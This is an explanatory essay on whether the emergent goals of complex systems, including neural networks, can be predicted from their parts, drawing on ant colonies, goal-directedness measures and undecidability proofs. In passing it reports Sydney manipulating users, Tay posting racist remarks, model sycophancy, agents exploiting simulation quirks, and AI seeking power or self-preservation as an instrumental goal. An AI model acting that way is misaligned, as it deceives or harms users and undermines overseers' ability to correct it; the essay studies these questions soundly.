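# Whether the Emergent Goals of Complex Systems Can Be Predicted from Their Components, and What This Means for Advanced AI

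## What does it mean to say that a complex system develops its own goals?

A complex adaptive system has many parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Ant colonies, markets, companies and brains are the usual examples. Such a system often moves steadily towards some outcome, as if it had a goal, although no designer specified that outcome and the parts need not seek it. This outcome is an emergent goal. Some AI researchers believe that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, are also complex adaptive systems and will acquire goals their developers cannot foresee.

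One example is an ant colony, whose components are the ants and the rules they follow. No ant gives orders. *The Ecology of Collective Behavior* (Gordon, 2014) describes the simple cues, mostly chemical, that regulate how colonies forage, maintain their nests and reproduce. In harvester ants, which gather scattered seeds, the cue is touch. A forager waiting in the nest is more likely to leave when returning ants brush it with their antennae more often. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models how these contacts match the colony's foraging to the food supply, without any ant surveying that supply.

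A property or behaviour is emergent when a whole has it but its parts on their own do not. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) gives the example of memory in ant colonies. A colony can retain the location of a food source or an old trail for months or even decades, while a single ant's memory lasts a few days at most. Some emergent behaviour looks purposeful. When longhorn crazy ants carry a large piece of food home together, some of them clear small debris from the path between the load and the nest. An ant can do this without itself knowing about the load (Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman, *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, 2025).

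### Steinhardt's argument

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that AI developers should expect emergent goals in their own systems. He starts with the difficulty of controlling complex adaptive systems, whose parts continually influence one another, so that an intervention sets off unplanned responses. For example, a highway built to relieve congestion can attract new drivers and make congestion worse.

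Steinhardt then argues that a system's actual goals rarely match its stated purpose. In some companies, for example, managers launch products to win promotion and then abandon them, whatever the company's declared principles. The goals also need not match what the system's members want. Well-intentioned people can do harm as a group, and self-interested people can create valuable products. Steinhardt suggests that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have a "goal" (Steinhardt's quotation marks) of keeping the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, close to 1. Steinhardt concludes from such cases that emergent goals are hard to predict from a system's components. Two goals do recur often, however: self-preservation and growth. Evolution explains them in living things, but bureaucracies and companies show them too. Finally, Steinhardt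 argues that deep neural networks belong to the same class of system.

The pandemic example counts against the step about prediction. Nobody wanted R to equal 1, but that outcome can be derived from one fact about the parts: people take more care when cases rise and less when cases fall. When R is above 1, cases grow, people become more cautious and R falls. When R is below 1, the reverse happens, so R can settle only at 1. A goal may therefore differ from everybody's aims and still follow from a simple rule about how people behave. The recurrence of survival and growth as goals is also a problem for this step, because a forecaster who had never met any of a government bureau's employees could still predict with fair confidence that the bureau would resist abolition.

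To support the claim that neural networks are complex systems, Steinhardt points out that networks often learn several redundant copies of one function, that new kinds of behaviour appear when developers enlarge them, and that researchers noticed sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user) only after running large automated tests. Another example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot, which tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Steinhardt concedes that artificial neurons, unlike ants, people and firms, are not adaptive agents in their own right. One reply is a conjecture that groups of neurons could come to act like agents, much as a compulsion can sustain itself in a human brain. The other is that a deployed model is part of a larger system of users and other software. This is plainly true, but it makes the claim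 about the larger system rather than the network alone. Steinhardt also granted that emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks in 2023, but expected them to arise later.

The American paediatrician John Gall's *Systemantics* (1977, first published in 1975) states as an axiom that systems develop goals of their own as soon as they exist. Gall distinguished a system's stated purpose from what it really does, and both from the system's own goals, the most basic of which is to keep going. He first wrote that a system has a will to live, then more cautiously that it behaves "as if" it had one. His evidence is anecdotal. For example, the American Selective Service went on registering young men after the draft had ended, and the United Nations set aside a day's work on drought to debate whether its staff should keep flying first class. Gall also put the natural growth of any system at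 5 to 6 percent a year, a figure from C. Northcote Parkinson's comic study of bureaucracies. The Library of Congress catalogued the book under anecdotes and satire, which seems fair because Gall, though a shrewd observer, picked the cases that fit his claims.

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied several of Gall's axioms to AI, calling them highly simplified lessons. Their example of a system with its own goals was an AI that seeks power or self-preservation as a means to other ends. Steinhardt, in whose laboratory Hendrycks had been a doctoral student, cites Gall by chapter and credits Hendrycks as an early proponent of the view. Because the later texts draw on the earlier ones, the agreement among the three adds little to the evidence that each offers separately.

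### How a neural network is trained

Whether the analogy holds depends on how a neural network comes to behave as it does. A neural network is a very large mathematical function made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the output to the next layer. Large models have many billions of weights. A network's components are its weights and its architecture, which is the way its units are arranged.

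The weights start out random. Training then repeats one cycle an enormous number of times: the network receives an input and produces an output, and a formula scores how bad the output is. That score, the loss, is the training signal. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the training program changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

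new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, for example by playing a game or answering a question, and receives a reward that measures how well it did. Training then makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

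Developers choose a model's architecture, data and training signal, but nobody writes a goal into its weights. Whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward persists. Hendrycks observes that even experts did not foresee how much this simple procedure would produce. Language models trained only to predict text about everyday events acquired some understanding of those events because it improved their predictions. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents rewarded only for seeing or avoiding the other side learned to build forts out of boxes, to climb in over ramps, and finally to ride on top of a box across the arena by exploiting a quirk in the simulated physics. The agents found surprising ways to pursue goals that the designers had set, so this result does not show a system developing a surprising goal.

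### Three kinds of emergent goal

The phrase "emergent goal" covers three kinds of goal that arise in different ways. The first is the goal of a group, produced by interaction among members who do not hold it. An epidemic's reproduction number staying near 1 is a clear example, and predicting it requires knowing how people respond to one another. The second is a goal that a single system acquires through selection or training, such as whatever a neural network comes to pursue after millions of rewarded attempts. Predicting this kind requires knowing what was rewarded and in what circumstances. Some researchers concentrate on mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. The third is an instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps achieve something else, as a person saves money to buy a house. Someone who knows the system's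 final goal and surroundings can often work out its instrumental goals without examining its components.

Real cases mix these kinds of goals. Contacts between ants set a colony's rate of foraging, but natural selection shaped how ants respond to those contacts, because colonies whose ants responded badly left fewer descendants. Goals can also change kind when a means becomes an end, which Hendrycks calls "intrinsification." For example, people first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks argues that a similar process could occur in reinforcement learning if some condition regularly precedes reward.

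Most of Steinhardt's examples are groups, but the conclusion that matters for AI developers is about a single trained network, so it needs separate evidence. If a draft office outlives the draft, the explanation may simply be that its employees would lose their jobs if it closed. That explanation can't apply to a single program, which has no employees. If a program protects itself, the reason must be its training or the usefulness of survival for its other goals, and examples of bureaucracies do little to show whether either reason applies.

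### Four ways of predicting

Steinhardt's claim is about prediction from the parts, which works well for a bicycle. We can calculate a bicycle's speed without riding it. If the rider turns the pedals 60 times a minute, the rear wheel turns three times for each turn of the pedals, and the wheel is 2.1 metres around, the bicycle covers 378 metres a minute, or about 23 kilometres an hour. The equivalent for a neural network would be to work out what it will pursue from its weights and architecture.

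A forecaster can instead ignore the parts and look at the selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some variants or habits persist and others disappear. In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi offered a bounty for killing rats and accepted a tail as proof. Some residents began to breed rats for their tails, while others cut off the tails and let the animals go. The officials evidently overlooked that they were rewarding tails rather than dead rats. Someone who noticed this could have predicted that people would supply tails, without knowing anything about the residents. They might still have failed to predict the rat farms, because a reward specifies a result but not how to achieve it. With AI, this method starts from the training data and the training signal.

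Forecasters also reason from smaller or simpler versions of a system. This works well for some properties, such as metabolic rate. Among mammals and birds, it grows roughly as body mass to the power of three-quarters, so an animal five times as heavy as a horse should burn about 3.3 times as much energy. For other properties, the method fails badly. Hendrycks describes how 100 army ants on open ground walk in circles until they starve or die of exhaustion. Tens of thousands of the same ants hunt and travel as a colony, which a naturalist who had seen only the 100 would have had no reason to expect. AI developers face the same difficulty when they train small models to forecast large ones. The average loss of language models follows smooth curves as they grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly.

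The last method is to build the system and watch it. Medical researchers test new drugs on volunteers in clinical trials because no one can trace a drug through every reaction in the body. This method provides information only after the system exists, and only about the conditions of the trial. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, soon began to post racist and sexist remarks, which Hendrycks attributes to what it learned from other users.

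If Steinhardt is right that we can learn little about a network's goals from its components, three of the four methods remain available. The argument from complexity does not settle how good they are.

### The circularity objection

One of Steinhardt's readers replied in 2023 that the thesis is weakly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and things that are hard to understand are unsurprisingly hard to control. Applied to goals, the objection is that "the goals of complex systems are hard to predict" may only restate what people mean by "complex".

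Under Hendrycks's working definition, a system is complex when the whole has features that no one can, in practice, derive by analysing its parts in isolation. This makes failure to predict from isolated parts true by definition. Hendrycks acknowledges that complexity scientists share no standard definition, and that complexity can lie in our understanding of a system rather than in the system itself. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, looked irreducibly complex until physicists explained it by treating pairs of electrons, instead of single electrons, as the parts. Steinhardt defines complex systems as many interacting components that adapt and evolve together, which avoids the problem because it doesn't mention prediction. But Steinhardt also lists emergence as a hallmark of such systems and explains it as behaviour that does not easily reduce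 to behaviour at a smaller scale, which brings the problem back.

Testing the claim requires a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how well anyone forecasts the system, such as the number of parts, how densely they interact, or how strongly they adjust to one another. If the claim is right, forecasts made from the parts should get worse as that measure rises. Forecasters would need to state beforehand which goal they expect, in terms others can check, and what information they may use. They would also have to beat a simple guess, such as that the system will do whatever earns its reward, or that it will try to survive and grow. And they would need more than one attempt. The same critic complained that Steinhardt's examples mostly show a single intervention going wrong, when people who try repeatedly can learn from each failure.

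*Modeling Multi-Agent Self-Organization through the Lens of Higher Order Attractor Dynamics* (2017) describes a simulation by Wilensky in which 125 ants follow identical instructions: wander at random, carry any food back to the nest, release a chemical while carrying it, and move towards that chemical. Collective foraging emerges, although none of the instructions refers to the colony. But Wilensky designed the model to reproduce foraging that biologists had already observed, so it explains the behaviour without testing whether it could have been predicted. To test that, researchers would have to use the rules of an unfamiliar ant to predict what its colony will do before anyone has seen one.

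## When does a system count as having a goal?

Anyone who forecasts what a system will pursue needs a way to check the forecast later. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a system has a goal, but they give different results even for simple cases, such as a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat that controls a heater, and an ant colony. Most people would probably say that the ball has no goal and the colony has something like one, and would hesitate over the thermostat.

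### Predicting behaviour by assuming a goal

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires.

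This test is easy to pass. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, and he recalls an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning "wants" the best way to ground. We could equally say that the ball wants to be at the bottom of the bowl. That would correctly predict where the ball ends up, but it would predict nothing else, and physics already gives us that prediction.

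The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter condition, which is that the goal must unify facts that a mechanistic account would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. A thermostat fails the condition because one switch explains everything it does. Ant colonies do better, because different mechanisms produce their food-seeking behaviour. Someone who assumes that colonies seek food can expect harvester ants to send out more foragers when seeds are plentiful, and crazy ants to clear the path for a heavy load, although the mechanisms behind the two are quite different.

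One objection to defining goals by this kind of predictability is that whether a system has a goal may then depend on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians who could forecast human behaviour from physics alone, without ever thinking of us as wanting anything. According to *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page, he answers that these Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe.

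### Returning to a state after a disturbance

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, suggests a more physical test. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Francis Heylighen, 2022) interprets a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. Those starting points form the attractor's basin. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will return to the attractor.

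The ball returns to the bottom of the bowl from every side, so this test alone would give it a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and shows that it is hard to solve by requiring more complexity. If we require at least two independent variables to govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with the temperature. If we require two independent forces to restore the system, a pendulum with a steel weight qualifies when a magnet is placed under it. Neither pendulum has a goal. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive account, free of any notion of what is good, can succeed.

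Heylighen solves this by requiring an attractor far from equilibrium, where a system can stay only by using energy. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed one must intervene to reach a state that would otherwise not last. This requirement excludes the ball but includes the heated room, which would cool in winter without fuel, and the colony, which would starve if it stopped foraging.

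In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) consider recovery from disturbance too permissive a test of agency, since a flame and a hurricane can also keep themselves going. They want to know what sets the standard that a system returns to. A cell's parts maintain the cell and depend on it, whereas a designer or user gives a thermostat its purpose. That distinction matters to biologists who want to explain life, but a forecaster may not need it. To test a forecast that a colony will restore its rate of foraging, an experimenter can remove some foragers and measure whether the rate recovers, without knowing what set the colony's standard.

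### Changing what actions achieve

A flame can recover from a draught, but it will not look for a new candle. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to capture what the flame lacks. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

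The paper's worked example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to the left, it is an agent whose goal is to get the cheese.

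The ball fails, because it would roll off if someone turned the bowl upside down. The thermostat also fails. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. An ant colony whose members follow fixed rules probably fails for the same reason as the thermostat. It sends out fewer foragers when contacts become rare, but if frequent contacts came to signal danger, the ants would presumably keep leaving the nest. Natural selection could change the rule over many generations, so the colony together with its evolutionary history passes.

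Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, while the trained network generally is not, because its weights no longer change. This conclusion fits simple game-playing networks better than language models, which can change their behavior without further training when their input describes new consequences of their actions.

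### Measuring how much a goal explains

Two of the same researchers, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later found that this definition can give opposite answers for two equivalent diagrams of the mouse and its cheese, depending on which quantities the modeller labels as mechanisms. The definition also gives only a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes or no with a score, based on Dennett's idea, for how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

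To calculate it, they describe the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They then build a range of imaginary agents with that goal, from hopeless to perfect. Each achieves a given average success and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Finally, they pick the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system and compare it with pure chance:

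score = average of [ln(probability the best model gives to the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for chance, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always moves away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

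On this measure, the ball scores 0.69 if we treat its first movement as a decision, because it always moves towards the middle of the bowl from either side. A thermostat that always sets its switch correctly gets the same score. A colony that adjusted its foraging in the right direction in eight cases out of ten would score only 0.19. The formula measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, but the user must decide whether the behaviour involves any decision.

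In an experiment that bears directly on forecasting, MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a small grid to a target while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to two, the best possible agent's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. They also searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and its score fell only from 34.3 to 32.1. The agent went to the nearest target square as if no other counted, so its behaviour supported a narrower goal than the one its designers had rewarded.

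MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes only the situations in which they observed the system, so a different goal that matches the real one in those situations will score equally well. The score also depends heavily on the chosen outcome. Any system that acts predictably scores as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces.

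### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such difficulties are unavoidable and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and the model contains assumptions that its users rarely state.

The diagrams assume that we can specify a goal precisely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and an observer who sees only the run cannot tell which. The diagrams also assume that we can separate what an agent wants from what it is able to do. If the mouse will meet a black hole whichever way it goes, random wandering and determined pursuit look the same. Finally, they assume a single agent whose success does not depend on anyone else's decisions. When two mice race for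 one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system does not obviously help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that the weights do not reveal a network's goal because so many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence, because sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing a goal, and researchers usually examine a network's activity as it runs, which may be more revealing than its weights.

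The paper proposes putting several AI agents into a realistic simulation and observing how persistently they behave, how they respond to norms and how they intervene in their surroundings, without first assuming any goal. It acknowledges that the results will be relevant only to the extent that the simulation resembles actual use. Even with a realistic simulation, somebody must still decide which behaviour counts as persistent and what it is directed towards.

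Forecasts can still be scored despite this objection. If two forecasters agree beforehand on the outcome, the situations and the formula, they will calculate the same score, even if a third person would have chosen differently.

### Lenia

Lenia is a useful test case because it is a simulated world whose rules researchers know completely. It is a grid of cells, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the program computes a weighted average of the values around each cell, and a fixed formula uses that average to raise or lower the cell's own value. Some starting patterns hold together and glide across the grid, and researchers call these creatures.

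Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, placed four creatures in ten environments containing blind regions, from which their cells could receive no information. They started each creature in 360 different directions and ran each simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt their edges, although nobody had designed or selected them to do so. The researchers named this avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. The fourth creature usually died on contact with a blind region.

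They then blocked a tiny patch at each point of each creature's body. The spots where this made a creature turn sharply lay next to the spots where it killed the creature or destroyed its form, and sharp turns followed only long, distorted recoveries. Cool and colleagues explain the apparent fear as a by-product of the creature keeping its shape. The shape is an attractor, meaning that the creature tends to return to it after a disturbance. Nothing fixes the creature's direction of travel, so it can come out of the disturbance facing another way.

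Whether these creatures have goals depends on the test. The intentional stance predicts three of them fairly well. They also return to an attractor, but Lenia has nothing corresponding to energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes them along with the ball. Cool and colleagues object to that restriction and would prefer a continuous scale that includes both the creatures and the ball. The creatures probably don't meet Kenton and colleagues' definition, because their fixed rules give them no way to learn that a blind region has become harmless.

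Cool and colleagues cannot yet tell from a set of rules alone whether a creature will avoid blind regions, so they have to run the simulation. The study covers only four creatures and one kind of disturbance, which is too little to rule out a shortcut. But it does show that a system's goal may not be obvious even to someone who knows its simple parts completely.

### Preferences and errors in language models

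Research on goals in language models has mostly studied the models' choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) examined whether models have coherent values or only repeat opinions. It presented models with choices across many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. No utility function can do so if a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. A group that votes by majority can have such circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. The paper also tested whether models value gambles consistently. If one outcome is worth 10 and another 0, an even chance of either should be worth 5.

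The main finding of *Utility Engineering* is that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. This is evidence against the view that their answers are random, but it does not settle whether the models are parroting, since a good imitation of a person with consistent opinions would also be consistent. Stated preferences also do not show what a model will do when given a task.

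Critics doubt that models' answers are stable enough to reveal values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. If a preference depends on the order of the options, it is a poor basis for prediction.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied models' mistakes in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). A model with the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while a confused model's errors should vary. They therefore split a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes when the model repeats the task. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its incoherence is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other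 half, its average is correct, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

In one study, errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is compatible with the results on preferences, because a model can give consistent answers to short questions and still act inconsistently in a long task. But consistent errors don't prove that a model has a goal, since it may simply make the same arithmetic mistake every time. A model with a steady goal may also fail in varied ways because the task is hard.

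### Making a prediction checkable

Anyone forecasting a system's goal must specify where the system begins and ends, since a thermostat considered together with its designers can pass a test for having a goal that the thermostat alone fails. For AI, the forecaster must specify whether the system is a finished model or the process that trains it. The forecaster must also define the outcome narrowly enough to exclude rival goals, and give the range of situations in which the system is expected to pursue it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* suggested that a description of a system's goal should have to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as explain its past behaviour.

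Suppose a developer suspects that a chatbot seeks its users' approval. The developer could predict that the finished model will endorse a user's mistaken belief in at least 60 percent of 500 new questions, whether the user mentions the belief before or after the question. The developer could also predict that this rate will halve when users say they want to be corrected. A model that seeks approval should change its answers once agreement no longer earns approval, while one that simply repeats what it reads should keep agreeing.

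## Is it possible in principle to predict a whole from its parts?

Physicists knew the laws needed to explain superconductivity about 30 years before anyone used them to explain it. In his 1972 article "More Is Different", the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that we should expect such gaps. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but someone who can trace a large system's behaviour back to those laws may still be unable to predict that behaviour from the laws. So a system's parts may determine its goals even if no one can calculate those goals from the parts.

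### Weak and strong emergence

Some philosophers believe that a whole can have causal powers that do not come from the workings of its parts. They call this strong emergence. If an ant colony's goal were strongly emergent, the goal itself would affect how the ants behave, and a forecaster who knew every rule the ants follow would still mispredict what the colony does. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same few scientific papers, which were about 25 years old by then.

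Bedau proposes a more modest idea, weak emergence. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two square of living cells never changes, because each of them has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The R pentomino, which has only five cells, is much harder to predict. It spreads and sends smaller patterns gliding across the grid, and the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

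Critics object that the need for a simulation is a fact about our knowledge, not about the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* responds by interpreting weak emergence in a way that does concern the system itself. Bedau answers that even a being that could calculate vastly faster than we can would have to simulate. That is true only if no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved this for the R pentomino, and Bedau claims only that no shortcut is known.

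If a complex system's goals are weakly emergent, a forecaster with an accurate simulation can predict them from the parts. But the simulation also has to include the outside conditions. Even though the developer of a neural network can copy it exactly, they can't copy all the people and software it will interact with.

### Systems with no shortcut

Someone who knows a bicycle's speed can calculate how far it will travel in 1,000 hours with no more work than for one hour. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut. A shortcut works only if the forecaster's calculation is more powerful than the one the system performs. But some systems can act as universal computers, meaning that with the right starting conditions they can carry out any calculation that any computer can. No forecaster's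 computer is more powerful than that, so in general the only way to find out what such a system will do after a million steps is to work through all of them. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, of which the Game of Life is one. The simplest are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. One of them, rule 110, is a universal computer.

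Wolfram conjectures that irreducibility is the normal case in nature. One could in theory build universal computers out of chemical reactions or colliding spheres, although he admits that the constructions are arcane. He also accepts that answering some questions about an irreducible system may take much less computation than a full simulation. The question of what the system will end up pursuing might be one of them.

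### A magnet whose magnetisation nobody can calculate

Undecidability is a more serious obstacle to prediction than irreducibility, which only makes prediction slow. A question is undecidable when no procedure can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. A programmer could then write another program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stopping if H predicts that it will loop forever. H would be wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

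Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, used undecidability to strengthen Anderson's claim. They studied a standard model of a magnet, a flat grid of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin is in state 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four neighbours. The proof concerns the arrangement of spins that has the lowest energy:

1. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins that work as logic gates. When something fixes the input spins on one edge of a block, the block has its lowest energy only if the spins on the opposite edge show the correct output.
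2. They tile the blocks so that each layer of the grid holds one time step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along the first row sets the automaton's starting pattern.
3. They choose an automaton that is a universal computer. The lowest-energy state of an infinite grid then contains the complete history of a computation.
4. In such an automaton, the average share of living cells over all time can depend on the result of the computation. No procedure can therefore calculate this share in every case.
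5. They add large "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 1 or all 0 depending on whether the cell that feeds them is alive. These blocks dominate the grid, so its magnetisation, which is the proportion of spins in state 1, gives away the share of living cells.

Anyone who could calculate the magnetisation of every such grid could also answer the undecidable question about the automaton, so magnetisation is undecidable too. This is true even though the forecaster knows every interaction between the spins and the same block repeats across the whole grid. The proof shows only that no single method works for all magnets of this type, and many of them are easy to solve.

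### Reading a goal from a program's code

Rice's theorem, on which Gu and colleagues also rely, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to any property of a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether the program has it. This is true even of a property as simple as squaring the input.

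The theorem applies to goals if we define them by behaviour. Suppose a procedure could tell, from any program's code, whether the program will steer a robot towards cheese. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, steers the robot towards cheese. The new program steers the robot towards cheese only if P stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

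Similar results hold for the states in which a system ends up, which matter if we think of goals as attractors. The limit set of a cellular automaton contains the patterns that can still occur however long it has been running. Jarkko Kari proved that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable, as *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* reports. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) shows that if we fix the number of values a cell can take, the only non-trivial property a procedure can decide is whether every pattern has a possible predecessor.

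### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but some programs are easy to predict. For example, a program whose only instruction is "multiply the input by itself" squares its input. AI developers only need a method that works for the systems they build, and they can favour designs that are easier to check. They could also use a method that sometimes gives no answer, which the theorem allows.

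The magnet proof requires an infinite grid, and real magnets are finite. Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection and agree that most scientists consider finite systems computable. They reply that physicists understand real materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. This justifies studying infinite magnets, but it does not make any real magnet's magnetisation incalculable.

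A finite system that follows fixed rules eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats the same cycle. A forecaster can therefore settle any question about its long-run behaviour by running the system until it repeats. But this may take far too long, because even a row of 300 two-state cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

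Better methods may not help much. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) describes a counterpart of Rice's theorem for finite networks of interacting parts. It covers every property of a network's behaviour that can be expressed in first-order logic, a basic formal language. Each property is either trivial or so hard to check that a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. For example, it is this hard to check whether a network has a state it would never leave. These results, too, concern the worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

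A typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise for a single run. A developer could in principle find out whether the network would ever produce a certain output by trying every input. If the network accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs to try. Predicting a network's behaviour from its components is therefore possible in principle, but it may require more computation than is available.

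### Simple rules for blocks of cells

Forecasters rarely need every detail of a system, so they can often coarse-grain it. This means describing it by grouped or averaged quantities and discarding the rest, as we do when we give the temperature of a gas instead of the speed of each molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a label, and looked for a rule that would predict the later labels from the present labels alone. For 240 of the 256 automata, they found a rule that was exactly right for every possible starting pattern.

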